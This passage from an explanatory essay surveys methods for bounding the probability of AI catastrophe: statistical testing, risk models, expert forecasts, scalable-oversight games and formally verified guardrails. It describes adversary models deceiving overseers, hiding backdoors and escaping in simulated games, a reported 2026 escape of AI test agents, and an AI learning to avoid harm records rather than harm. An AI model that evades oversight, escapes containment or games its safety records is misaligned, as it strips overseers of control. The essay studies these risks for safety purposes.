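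For an image classifier, the test starts with a picture the system recognises correctly. The tester makes many slightly altered copies, with glare or noise for example, and records the system's confidence in the most likely wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a bell curve, the tester uses the curve to calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. The tester repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error.

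Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an automatic braking system and a target of one failure in a billion hours. They note that a developer can calculate the required sample size in advance, but they do not calculate it for this example. For a margin of one in a billion and 99 percent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 billion billion pictures, which would take seven billion years to process at ten a second. A rule like 3/*n* requires only 4.6 billion trials without a failure at the same confidence, but a braking system that processes ten pictures a second would need a much lower limit per picture to meet the hourly target.

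Another weakness is that the method assumes scores follow a bell curve. A one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations from the average, and a few thousand scores are too few to tell whether the curve still fits that far out. In one check on a language model with simulated typing errors, the method estimated 94.44 percent where the true figure was 94.61 percent. That is close, but the error is 1.7 million times as large as one in a billion. Scores in that kind of test often don't follow a bell curve, and the formal guarantee doesn't apply when they don't.

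The braking example contains no measured failure rate, and the certificate excludes deliberate attacks and conditions outside the agreed range. The proposal could suit narrow systems with modest targets, but it offers no way to certify a frontier model against catastrophe.

### Where a limited task makes the figure attainable

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* applies the same inequality to a warning system and gets a practical answer. The system uses a camera and a neural network to spot no-entry signs while an aircraft is taxiing. Pilots are still the main protection against a wrong turn, so a failure counts as minor, and the permitted rate is two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. The system takes 12 pictures as it approaches a sign and confirms the sign if the network recognises it in at least six. The network can therefore miss the sign in up to 12 percent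 of individual pictures and the system will still meet the target. The paper sets the limit at 10 percent and calculates that about 26,400 independent pictures would be enough to check the network's error rate.

This works because the system only has to recognise one kind of sign, at low speed, within 85 metres. But the calculation treats misses on successive pictures as independent. If low sun hid the sign in all 12 pictures on one approach in 1,000, the system would miss five times as many signs as the target allows.

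Driverless cars have a more varied task, but their makers can count failures on real roads. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the rule of three to the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they were no more dangerous than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

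By September 2025, Waymo's taxis had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company reported about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Serious injuries are common enough for that comparison to be informative, but deaths are much rarer. Even a record with no deaths over that distance would only have put an upper limit of 2.4 per 100 million miles on the death rate, more than twice the human rate that RAND used.

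The target for cars is also much looser than for aircraft. At 25 miles an hour, one death per 100 million miles is about one death per four million hours. And a company can start with a few cars in one city and correct its mistakes, because a crash harms a limited number of people. Lohn observes that this approach is less useful for nuclear power, where one failure could do so much harm that engineers try to calculate the risk before operation. A model that might escape human control poses the same difficulty, because its developer cannot learn the failure rate by letting it fail.

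## Estimates built from risk models and expert judgement

No AI has yet caused a catastrophe, so analysts can't calculate the probability of one from past frequency. They can instead break the catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each, as the *Reactor Safety Study* did for core damage in 1975, or ask experts to estimate the overall probability. People have used both methods for AI, and their estimates range from less than 1 percent to 90 percent, though not all are for the same event.

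### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts the nuclear method to general-purpose AI. Assessors list what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and what it could damage. For each item, they suppose it became as strong as it plausibly could while the rest stayed the same, and ask what new harm would be possible. They look for harm that an AI causes by succeeding as well as by failing, since an AI that competently carries out a dangerous plan may do more damage than one that makes mistakes. Then they trace each harm step by step from the system to its victims and estimate its likelihood and severity.

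The method groups likelihoods into broad bands by order of magnitude, because assessors cannot give precise probabilities for events with no history. Wisakanto and colleagues also prefer a rough look at many dangers to a precise study of a few, which makes the method good at finding dangers that assessors had overlooked. It is less useful for a target of one in 100 million, because assessors have the least evidence about the lowest bands.

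*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research group SaferAI, presents nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from an amateur redirecting a company's invoices to a state stealing secrets. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage in dollars. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers split the attack into stages, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it, and assumed that the attacker must succeed at every stage. They first estimated each number without AI, mostly from crime data and past cases, then estimated how AI would change it.

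Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the changes for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They answered specific questions, such as how many attackers there will be if an AI can solve a particular hacking problem. For each one, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and revised them. Each expert had to make up to 50 estimates, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers had a language model play five imaginary experts. To combine the answers, a computer picks an expert, draws a value for each input from that expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are.

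In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage. In the other two it appeared to lower the damage, which Murray and colleagues attribute partly to the language model giving narrower ranges than the original estimates. For ransomware, the human experts and the language model gave similar chances of success, but the humans' estimates of the increase in total damage were in some cases more than ten times as large. One human expert estimated one quantity at a third of its value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that value. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. A model of a catastrophe would have even less data to draw on, because cybercrime happens every day and leaves records.

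### A worked chain

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) intend the same approach to cover biological weapons and loss of control, though they have tested it only on cyberattacks. The table uses invented numbers to apply the approach to an AI-assisted attack on a power grid that ends in mass death.

| Input | Assumed value | Frequency of getting this far |
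|---|---|---|
| Groups willing to attack | 20 | |
| Attempts by each group | 1 every 2 years | 10 per year |
| The attackers get into the network | 1 in 5 | 2 per year |
| They reach the control systems | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 per year |
| They cause a long blackout | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 per year |
| The blackout kills on a mass scale | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50,000 per year |

Because the inputs multiply, a tenfold change in any one of them changes the estimate tenfold. If AI raised the chance of reaching the control systems from one in 20 to one in two, the risk would rise to one in 5,000 per year. If instead only one long blackout in 1,000 killed on that scale, the risk would fall to one in 500,000 per year. Smaller changes in several inputs compound, so if AI doubled the number of attempts and the chance of success at each of the attack's three stages, the risk would be 16 times as high.

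Errors in the inputs compound too. Suppose each of the six inputs might be three times too high or too low. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and a simulation would give an uncertainty of about a factor of 15 in each direction. But if every input is wrong in the same direction, perhaps because everyone underestimated AI, the factor is 729. The true figure could then be anywhere from one in 36 million to one in 70.

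Murray and colleagues argue that numbers are still worth having because evidence can prove them wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage does not rise, analysts know to revise the model, whereas a forecast of a "significant" increase is hard to refute. Numbers also let experts see exactly where they disagree. These are good reasons to model cybercrime, where the damage shows up every year. They are weaker for the last row of the table, since an analyst who set that number too low might not discover the error until the catastrophe happened.

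### The Compton constant

The best-known high estimate is from Tegmark, who calculated a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He calls the probability of losing control of a superintelligence the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, a physicist who assessed the danger of the first nuclear test.

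The term comes from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark wrote with three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The paper studies whether a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. Some companies hope to control superintelligence by having a trusted AI check a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted AI that checks the next.

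The researchers had language models play four games as overseer and as adversary. They measured the models' general ability with ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in 11. For each game, they worked out how skill in each role grows with general ability, then used those trends to calculate how often step-by-step oversight would succeed if the final AI were 400 points above the first overseer.

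| Game | What the overseer must do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players must identify a sixth who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two AIs is right about a text the judge cannot read | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| War game | Stop an AI at a fictional company from escaping | 9.4% |

Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Three steps with an 80 percent chance each would all succeed only 51 percent of the time. Adding a step makes each gap smaller but adds another chance to fail. The success rates in the table are for the best number of steps in each game.

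In the paper's war game, oversight succeeds 9.4 percent of the time and so fails 90.6 percent of the time. This is the closest result to a loss-of-control probability above 90 percent, which the main text does not state. Treating the failure rate as the chance of losing control of a real superintelligence requires several assumptions.

The size of the gap matters most, and the experiment does not show that a superintelligence would be 400 points ahead of its overseer. According to an online summary of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, success falls almost to zero at a gap of about 1,000 points, so a different choice of gap would have given a very different headline figure. The summary lists ratings from 1,103 to 1,377 for the models tested. That range is narrower than 400 points, so the calculation assumes that the trends continue beyond those models.

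The researchers also instructed the adversaries to deceive or escape, so 90.6 percent is the chance that oversight fails if the AI is trying to get out. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that a superintelligence would try, the probability of losing control in this way would be about 9 percent. The figure also depends on the choice of game. Debate would give 48 percent, although a judge who tossed a coin would do almost as well. In the war game, another language model decided who had won. The calculation treats the steps as independent. To read its result as the probability of losing control, one must also assume that a single failure is permanent and that no other safeguard would stop the AI.

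Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simplified, and they leave a realistic estimate of the Compton constant to future work. Until there is better evidence, their results are a good reason to doubt that step-by-step oversight will work, but they do not measure the risk from any real system.

The paper also shows how the risk accumulates if control depends on passing the same kind of test repeatedly. If each test carries a 1 percent risk of permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control falls to half after 69 tests. At one test a month, this would take less than six years.

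### Superforecasters and AI specialists

Researchers can also ask people for the final probability directly, without modelling the steps. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, describe a tournament that brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI specialist gave 3 percent, about eight times as much. The two groups' estimates hardly moved closer after months of debate.

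Even the superforecasters' figure of 0.38 percent is about one in 20,000 per year if spread equally over the period, which is nearly 5,000 times Russell's limit of one in 100 million.

The answers also depend on the wording of the question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5 percent. Other researchers were asked about the same outcome caused specifically by an inability to control AI, and their median was 10 percent, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one.

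Freitas Groff tried to base the estimates on history by comparing advanced AI with precedents such as the rise of human intelligence and the growth of corporations. The estimated chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on which precedents were chosen and how they were interpreted.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast. On extinction, the guests disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about values or present facts. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Evidence could in principle settle such questions, but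 some of it may arrive only once the systems exist.

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI specialists did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September.

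This record weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction. Those who thought the risk was small because powerful AI was far off should now raise their estimates. But Todd scored forecasts of abilities and revenue, not of disasters, so those who expected powerful AI to remain easy to control have much less reason to change their estimates.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

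The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past events, as insurers do with car crashes, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. The second is to calculate from known laws, as physicists do with asteroid impacts, but no comparable theory covers AI. The third is personal judgement, and they argue that nobody can test a forecaster's judgement about unique or very rare events.

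Over a few events, ordinary scoring barely distinguishes between forecasts of very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten unlikely events a 1 percent chance, and another gives each a 0.01 percent chance. If none of the events happens, their scores are almost the same, although their forecasts differ a hundredfold. It would take hundreds of similar events to tell the two forecasters apart. A good record on elections is therefore little help in judging whether someone's probability of extinction should be 1 percent or 0.01 percent.

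One reply is that governments cannot avoid judging the risk, because a government that lets companies build superintelligence has in effect decided that the danger is tolerable, even if it never states a number. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that governments should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risks, such as better defences against cyberattacks. That is sensible where such policies exist, but the decision whether to allow superintelligence at all depends heavily on the size of the risk.

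Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also applies to low estimates. If nobody can justify an estimated 10 percent chance of extinction, nobody can justify an estimate of one in 100 million either. They use this unreliability to oppose restrictions that depend on high estimates. Under Russell's proposal, it would support restrictions instead, because the developer must prove that the risk is low enough.

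### Accidents without a broken part

Some safety engineers object to modelling accidents as chains of events. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that many accidents in complex systems come from interactions between parts that are all working. Her examples include the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the sensors had probably sent a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, which the software treated as a landing, shutting down the engines while the probe was still about 40 metres up. Engineers knew that the sensors could produce such signals, and the software met its requirements. A fault tree that included only broken parts would have missed this accident.

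Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts using her method identify which limits a system must stay within, who or what enforces each limit, and how that enforcement could fail. For an AI agent, one limit might be that it never changes its own permissions. Analysts would then look for ways the agent could change them anyway, for example because two teams each assumed the other was checking. The method produces a list of design requirements but no probability.

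Wisakanto and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They concede that an AI can create paths to failure that no diagram of events contains, and they compare the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. Under their method, assessors look for combinations of abilities and for effects that spread through society, but they still have to think of them. SaferAI's models leave out entirely new kinds of attack. They also leave out improvements in defence, and that omission could make the estimates too high.

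Each path that analysts overlook makes the calculated total too low. A total above the target therefore gives a regulator good reason to say no, if the inputs are sound. When the total is below the target, the overlooked paths may still push the true risk above it.

### Learning from near misses

A near miss gives analysts some evidence about a chain of events before the whole chain has occurred. For decades the NRC has studied incidents that could have led to core damage. Its analysts take the failures that occurred as given and calculate the chance that the remaining ones would have followed. In the earlier example, a reactor that lost both grid power and its emergency generators would have had a one-in-ten chance of core damage. Regulators would treat that as a grave warning even if the remaining cooling worked and nobody was hurt.

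AI has had near misses too. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment. In an interview with the news programme Democracy Now!, Tegmark called the rogue agent a "canary in the coal mine". Analysts can use such an escape to replace a guess in their models with an observed event. If a model had put the rate at one escape per century, an escape in its first year would be strong evidence that the model was wrong.

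To use an escape to estimate the probability of losing control permanently, analysts also need to know how many tests ran without an escape, which gives the rate, and the chance that an escaped agent would defeat every other safeguard. As with Russell's red lines, nobody can yet model that chance. After an escape, the company will probably fix the weakness and may soon replace the model, so even an accurate rate goes out of date. Outsiders can count only the near misses that companies notice and report.

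### Asking insurers for a price

Carpenter (2026) proposes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government require insurers to price severe AI disasters, as it has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. Insurers are used to modelling events with little history, and to price a disaster, someone would have to specify what fails, for how long and who bears the cost.

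A premium, however, depends on both the probability of a disaster and its cost. A one-in-1,000 yearly chance of losing $10 billion and a one-in-100 yearly chance of losing $1 billion both cost an average of $10 million a year. A regulator could work back from a premium to a probability only if the policy covered a precisely defined loss, and would still have to allow for the insurer's profit and caution.

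In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Gabriel Weil argues for compulsory liability insurance. An auditor chosen by the developer has a reason to please it, whereas an insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money. This is an advantage over asking experts, who lose little if they are wrong. But an insurer cannot lose more than it has. One with $50 billion would be bankrupted by either a $100 billion disaster or a $10 trillion one, so its premium need not reflect the difference. Nobody could make a claim after human extinction, so an insurer could cover that risk for free without losing money.

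## Bounds derived by mathematical proof

Testing, risk models and expert judgement have not produced a credible upper bound on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Another approach is to derive one by mathematical proof. A proof can cover every case, including those nobody has thought to test, as long as its assumptions hold. This makes proof the main alternative to empirical alignment as a source of risk figures.

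*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this approach its name and a general design. Its co-authors include Russell, Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. The paper compares AI today with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but once engineers had better theories, the rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade.

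### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system has three components besides the AI. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states precisely which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification in the modelled world, and produces either a proof that it always does or an upper bound on the probability that it does not. If the bound is *p*, the developer can state that the probability of an unacceptable effect is no more than *p*, provided that the world model is right.

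The table shows the components for a water tank and for one of the proposal's examples, an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA.

| Component | Water tank | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|
| World model | How inflow and drainage change the water level | How molecular structure relates to disease |
| Specification | The tank never overflows | Reject any sequence that could help make a pathogen or poison |
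| Verifier | Checks the controller at every relevant water level | Checks that the risk from each accepted sequence is below a set limit |

The verifier can check the whole AI in advance or check each action before the AI carries it out. Checking each action does not require understanding how the AI chose it, so the AI could be as opaque as today's frontier models.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and automated red-teaming at level 4. They consider only the top three levels strong enough. At level 8, the verifier has not covered every case but can calculate how much is left to cover. Level 9 gives a true upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read.

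### A controller for a water tank

Suppose a neural network controls the drain of a tank ten metres high. Every minute it reads the water level and decides whether to open the drain. In the world model, at most 0.5 metres of water flows in each minute, and an open drain removes 0.6 metres. The specification is that the tank never overflows.

The verifier only has to prove that the network opens the drain whenever the level is between 9 and 9.5 metres. That range contains infinitely many levels, but the verifier can divide it into short intervals and calculate the limits of the network's output on each one. Water at 9 metres or below cannot rise past 9.5 metres in one minute. Between 9 and 9.5 metres the drain is open, so the level falls by at least 0.1 metres. So if the level starts below 9.5 metres, it will never go above that, however long the controller runs.

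Real drains can stick. Suppose the world model gives the drain at most a one-in-a-billion chance of sticking in any minute, and the tank can overflow only if the drain sticks. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance of an overflow in a year is at most about one in 1,900. The proof derives this bound from the figure for the drain, but someone still has to find out how often drains stick.

For more complicated systems, engineers can use a certificate, a function that gives every state of the system a danger score. The score is never negative, is at least 1 in every harmful state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. The chance of ever reaching a harmful state is then no greater than the starting score, so a system with a starting score of one in a billion meets a one-in-a-billion target. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair games, without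 borrowing, has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of ever holding £1,000.

Such a function is hard to find but much easier to check. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann therefore suggests training neural networks to find certificates for systems such as power grids, where nobody could write one by hand. A small, trusted program would then check the certificates.

### Relying on the most cautious plausible theory

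The tank's engineers know how water behaves, but an AI that acts in the wider world will face situations where several theories fit the evidence and nobody knows which is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to bound the probability of harm in such cases.

They imagine a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the danger, it may overlook a warning from the one who is right. If it uses the highest estimate, it cannot underestimate the danger. But a large committee will always include someone who predicts disaster, so it needs a way to exclude theories that the evidence has made implausible.

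Bayes' rule provides one. Each theory τ starts with a prior probability, P(τ), and the data D change it in proportion to how well the theory predicted them:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

The first result applies when the observations are independent and all come from the same source. For a proposed action *x*, the system multiplies each theory's probability by the probability of harm that theory predicts, then picks the theory with the highest product. After enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than this theory predicts. But the theorem does not give the amount of data needed, and an AI that changes its surroundings does not receive independent observations.

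The second result drops the assumption of independence. The system ranks theories from most to least probable and makes a shortlist. A theory gets onto the list if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If τ* is the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every action at every time:

P(harm | *x*, τ*, D) ≤ the highest P(harm | *x*, τ, D) on the shortlist, provided that α < δ × P(τ*)

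Suppose the data leave three theories, with probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent. Under these theories, the chance of harm from an action is one in a million, one in 1,000 and one in ten, respectively. The weighted average is about one in 900. If α is 0.001, all three theories are on the shortlist and the bound is one in ten. If α is 0.05, the third theory is excluded and the bound falls to one in 1,000.

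But the developer cannot choose α freely. If the true theory had a prior probability of one in 100, an α of 0.001 would guarantee the bound with slightly less than 90 percent confidence, and an α of 0.05 would give no guarantee at all. Meeting Russell's target of one in 100 million would also require the chance that the bound itself fails to be below one in 100 million, so α would have to be below one in 10 billion. The shortlist would then include extremely improbable theories, and if any of them predicted disaster, the AI could not act.

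Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. The machine exploded if it paid out more than a set amount, so an agent that pursued large rewards also risked an explosion. The agent was not told which of 1,024 theories described the payouts, and it learned from up to 25 pulls per game. A guardrail blocked any lever if its estimated chance of causing an explosion exceeded a limit. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

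With a very small α, the guardrail prevented most explosions but blocked almost every lever, so the agent earned little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1. At values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged the theories, and in some settings it had more explosions and lower rewards. The theories started out equally probable, so 95 percent confidence requires an α below about one in 20,000, and the settings that let the agent do something useful came with little or no guarantee.

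Even a guardrail using the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit on risk was 10 percent per pull, because a 10 percent risk on each of 25 pulls gives a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion.

The theorem assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and that the system can calculate all these probabilities exactly. For a realistic world model, a neural network would have to estimate them, and the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. Records of harm are another weak point because, as long as they are accurate, the theory that harm has occurred and the theory that someone has recorded harm fit the data equally well. An AI could therefore learn to avoid the record instead of the harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting any tampering with the records as harm.

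Michael Cohen, one of the researchers, has since co-written *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), which describes a different way to make an agent cautious. The agent always receives rewards between 0 and 1 but assigns some probability to a huge loss. Once it regularly receives high rewards, it estimates that trying anything new offers little gain and risks that loss. If its expected reward falls too low, it hands control to a trusted mentor, such as a human operator. It also hands over control at random to learn from mentors, with a probability that falls from 10 percent at the thousandth step to 1 percent at the millionth.

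Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, and that it will not cause any sufficiently simple kind of event that no mentor has caused. The second guarantee concerns novelty and does not give a probability of catastrophe. The agent is a variant of AIXI, an idealised learner that no computer can run exactly.

### Safeguarded AI and LawZero in 2026

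The largest public test of guaranteed safe AI was meant to be Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). When the programme began in 2024, ARIA aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that verified its actions.

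The programme has since become less ambitious about controlling frontier AI. In November 2025 it cancelled a competition to fund a team that would train specialised AI for the work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes the programme's director, David Dalrymple, as saying that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for the team into tools for writing and checking proofs.

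In May 2026 Nora Ammann, by then the programme's director, wrote that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. As a demonstration, Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Such a firewall would make some AI-assisted attacks harder, but it would not bound the chance that people lose control of an AI.

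Bengio is pursuing the idea of an AI guardrail through LawZero, a non-profit he launched in Montreal in June 2025. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists. Its main project is "Scientist AI", which LawZero (2025) describes as a system that tries to understand and explain data rather than imitate people. Scientist AI is non-agentic, meaning it does not pursue its own goals. One planned use is to judge the actions of other AI systems and block dangerous ones.

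LawZero has since gained a formal safety case for this design, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026). A safety case can support a numerical estimate but does not have to include one. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to $300 million, far more than Bengio's approach had a year earlier, as Fortin reported in *ALL IN 2026* (2026). The theorem behind the approach still needs a practical method for estimating the probabilities.

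### Can anyone model people and society?

A world model for the tank needs two rules. No world model exists for a general-purpose AI, and one would have to cover everything people might do with the AI's answers and how markets, governments and other AI systems would react.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They propose describing a range of things people might do and requiring the AI to be safe whichever of those things happens. This suits a self-driving car, because there is a limit to how fast pedestrians can move, but it works badly for a chatbot. If a reader might do anything with an answer, the verifier can hardly prove that any useful answer is harmless.

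They also argue that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can make complicated plans that reliably succeed. That would require an accurate model of the world, so a good enough model must be possible. But a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan, while an AI trying to escape only needs to predict the world well enough for one plan to work. The AI's knowledge might also be encoded in billions of weights that nobody can interpret.

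### Can anyone define harm?

Harm is harder to define than overflowing because it depends on context, as safety does in Russell's argument for red lines. A developer could substitute something measurable, such as hospital admissions, but a capable AI might then keep admissions low by discouraging people from seeking treatment.

Supporters of formal methods have several partial answers to the problem of defining harm. A system can keep multiple interpretations of "harm" and weight them by plausibility. Ammann suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing. This baseline is sensible, but someone must still decide which outcomes are harmful.

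A more promising answer is to write narrower specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues give the examples of a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted region. These resemble Russell's red lines, and engineers could state most of them precisely. Each would block one route to catastrophe, but a regulator who wanted a figure for the total risk would still need the probabilities of all the other routes.

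Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal definition of what the AI should aim for. Empirical alignment can partly avoid this need, because human raters can recognise a bad answer without defining what makes it bad. Their judgements can improve a model's behaviour, but they do not give a verifier a precise property to prove.

### Proofs about the model and facts about the world

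In 2024 Andrew Dickson objected that formal proofs are about models, not the world itself. In the tank example, the proof assumed that at most 0.5 metres of water would come in each minute. If a storm brings in 0.7 metres a minute, the tank can overflow even though the proof contains no mistake.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. Even a complete theory of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells that people have to discover by observation.

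One remedy is to include in the calculation the chance that the world model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Even if the tank's model had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any minute, this would guarantee only 59 percent for a year, so the allowance for model error would matter far more than the drain.

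Another remedy is to keep checking the model while the AI is running. A monitor compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a simpler backup system takes over if they disagree. Developers can also approve the AI for a short period at a time, so the proof does not have to cover the distant future. These precautions are useful for a power grid or a car, as long as the backup can bring it to a safe state. They would be much less useful against loss of control, because people might already be unable to stop the AI when the monitor detected the error.

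Every method, including testing, depends on assumptions about the world. One advantage of proof is that the developer has to write them down, so a regulator can challenge the limit of 0.5 metres before the storm comes. Proofs are therefore still useful evidence despite Dickson's objection, but the objection does mean that treating a bound on the model as a bound on the real risk requires good evidence for the model.

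### What cheaper proofs would change

Formal verification has long been expensive because verifying even simple programs took rare specialists many hours. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of this work. They suggested training an AI only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would become good at proofs without learning much about the world it might otherwise try to influence. They also expected the cost to fall with use, because developers could reuse specifications and methods for each new system but would have to repeat a full set of tests each time.

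Progress since then has largely supported them on cost. By late 2026 AI systems were proving important results in mathematics and writing the proofs in a form that a computer can check. The AI does not have to be trustworthy, because a proof checker, which needs only a few hundred lines of code, rejects the proof if the AI makes a mistake or tries to cheat. A proof also has to cover every case, whereas an AI can pass software tests by handling only the cases tested.

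AI now also writes a lot of software that needs checking. Ammann cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biologists, which would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. If AI can supply a proof along with the code, cost is no longer a strong reason to leave critical software unverified.

The other objections remain. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because the statement to prove is already precise and nobody has to check it against the physical world. Nobody has yet written down a statement about a frontier model that would mean "this system will not cause a catastrophe", and making the wrong statement easier to prove would not make anyone safer. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, people will have to put most of their effort into checking the specifications and assumptions.

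AI can help with that too, for instance by finding cases where two versions of a specification give different results. But a proof checker cannot check whether a specification matches what people want. If an AI wrote both the specification and the proof, a person would have to understand the specification well enough to notice anything missing.

### Is verification impossible in principle?

Two 2025 preprints by Jasper Yao claim that no amount of progress will help. *The Alignment Trap* argues that checking the safety of a capable AI is computationally intractable. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* goes further and argues that any useful AI must fail catastrophically. Because Yao wrote both, they do not provide independent support for each other.

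The second preprint starts from the theorem that large enough neural networks can approximate any continuous function. Yao argues that almost all functions are full of "catastrophes", that useful AI must learn such functions, and that it must therefore be unsafe. But Yao uses "catastrophe" to mean a point where a small change in the input causes a large change in the output, which need not harm anyone. A thermostat that switches on at 19 degrees has such a point. The theorem also shows only what networks can represent, and that includes functions that never do anything dangerous.

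Yao's formula also wrongly makes the share of safe inputs fall when the definition of safety considers only smaller changes in the input, even though a smaller change is less likely to cross a boundary where the output jumps. Yao then concludes that no AI can guarantee another's safety, because the checking AI would have catastrophes of its own. But in formal verification, a short conventional program checks the proof, so an unreliable AI can search for it.

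*The Alignment Trap* presents five separate arguments. One is that safe systems have "measure zero" among all possible systems, so a randomly chosen system would have no chance of being safe. This cannot be true in general. If all of a network's outputs are well within the safe range, they will stay there after any small enough change to its weights, so there is a region of safe networks around it. In the preprint's own experiment, 0.372 percent of 50,000 randomly chosen systems met its safety threshold.

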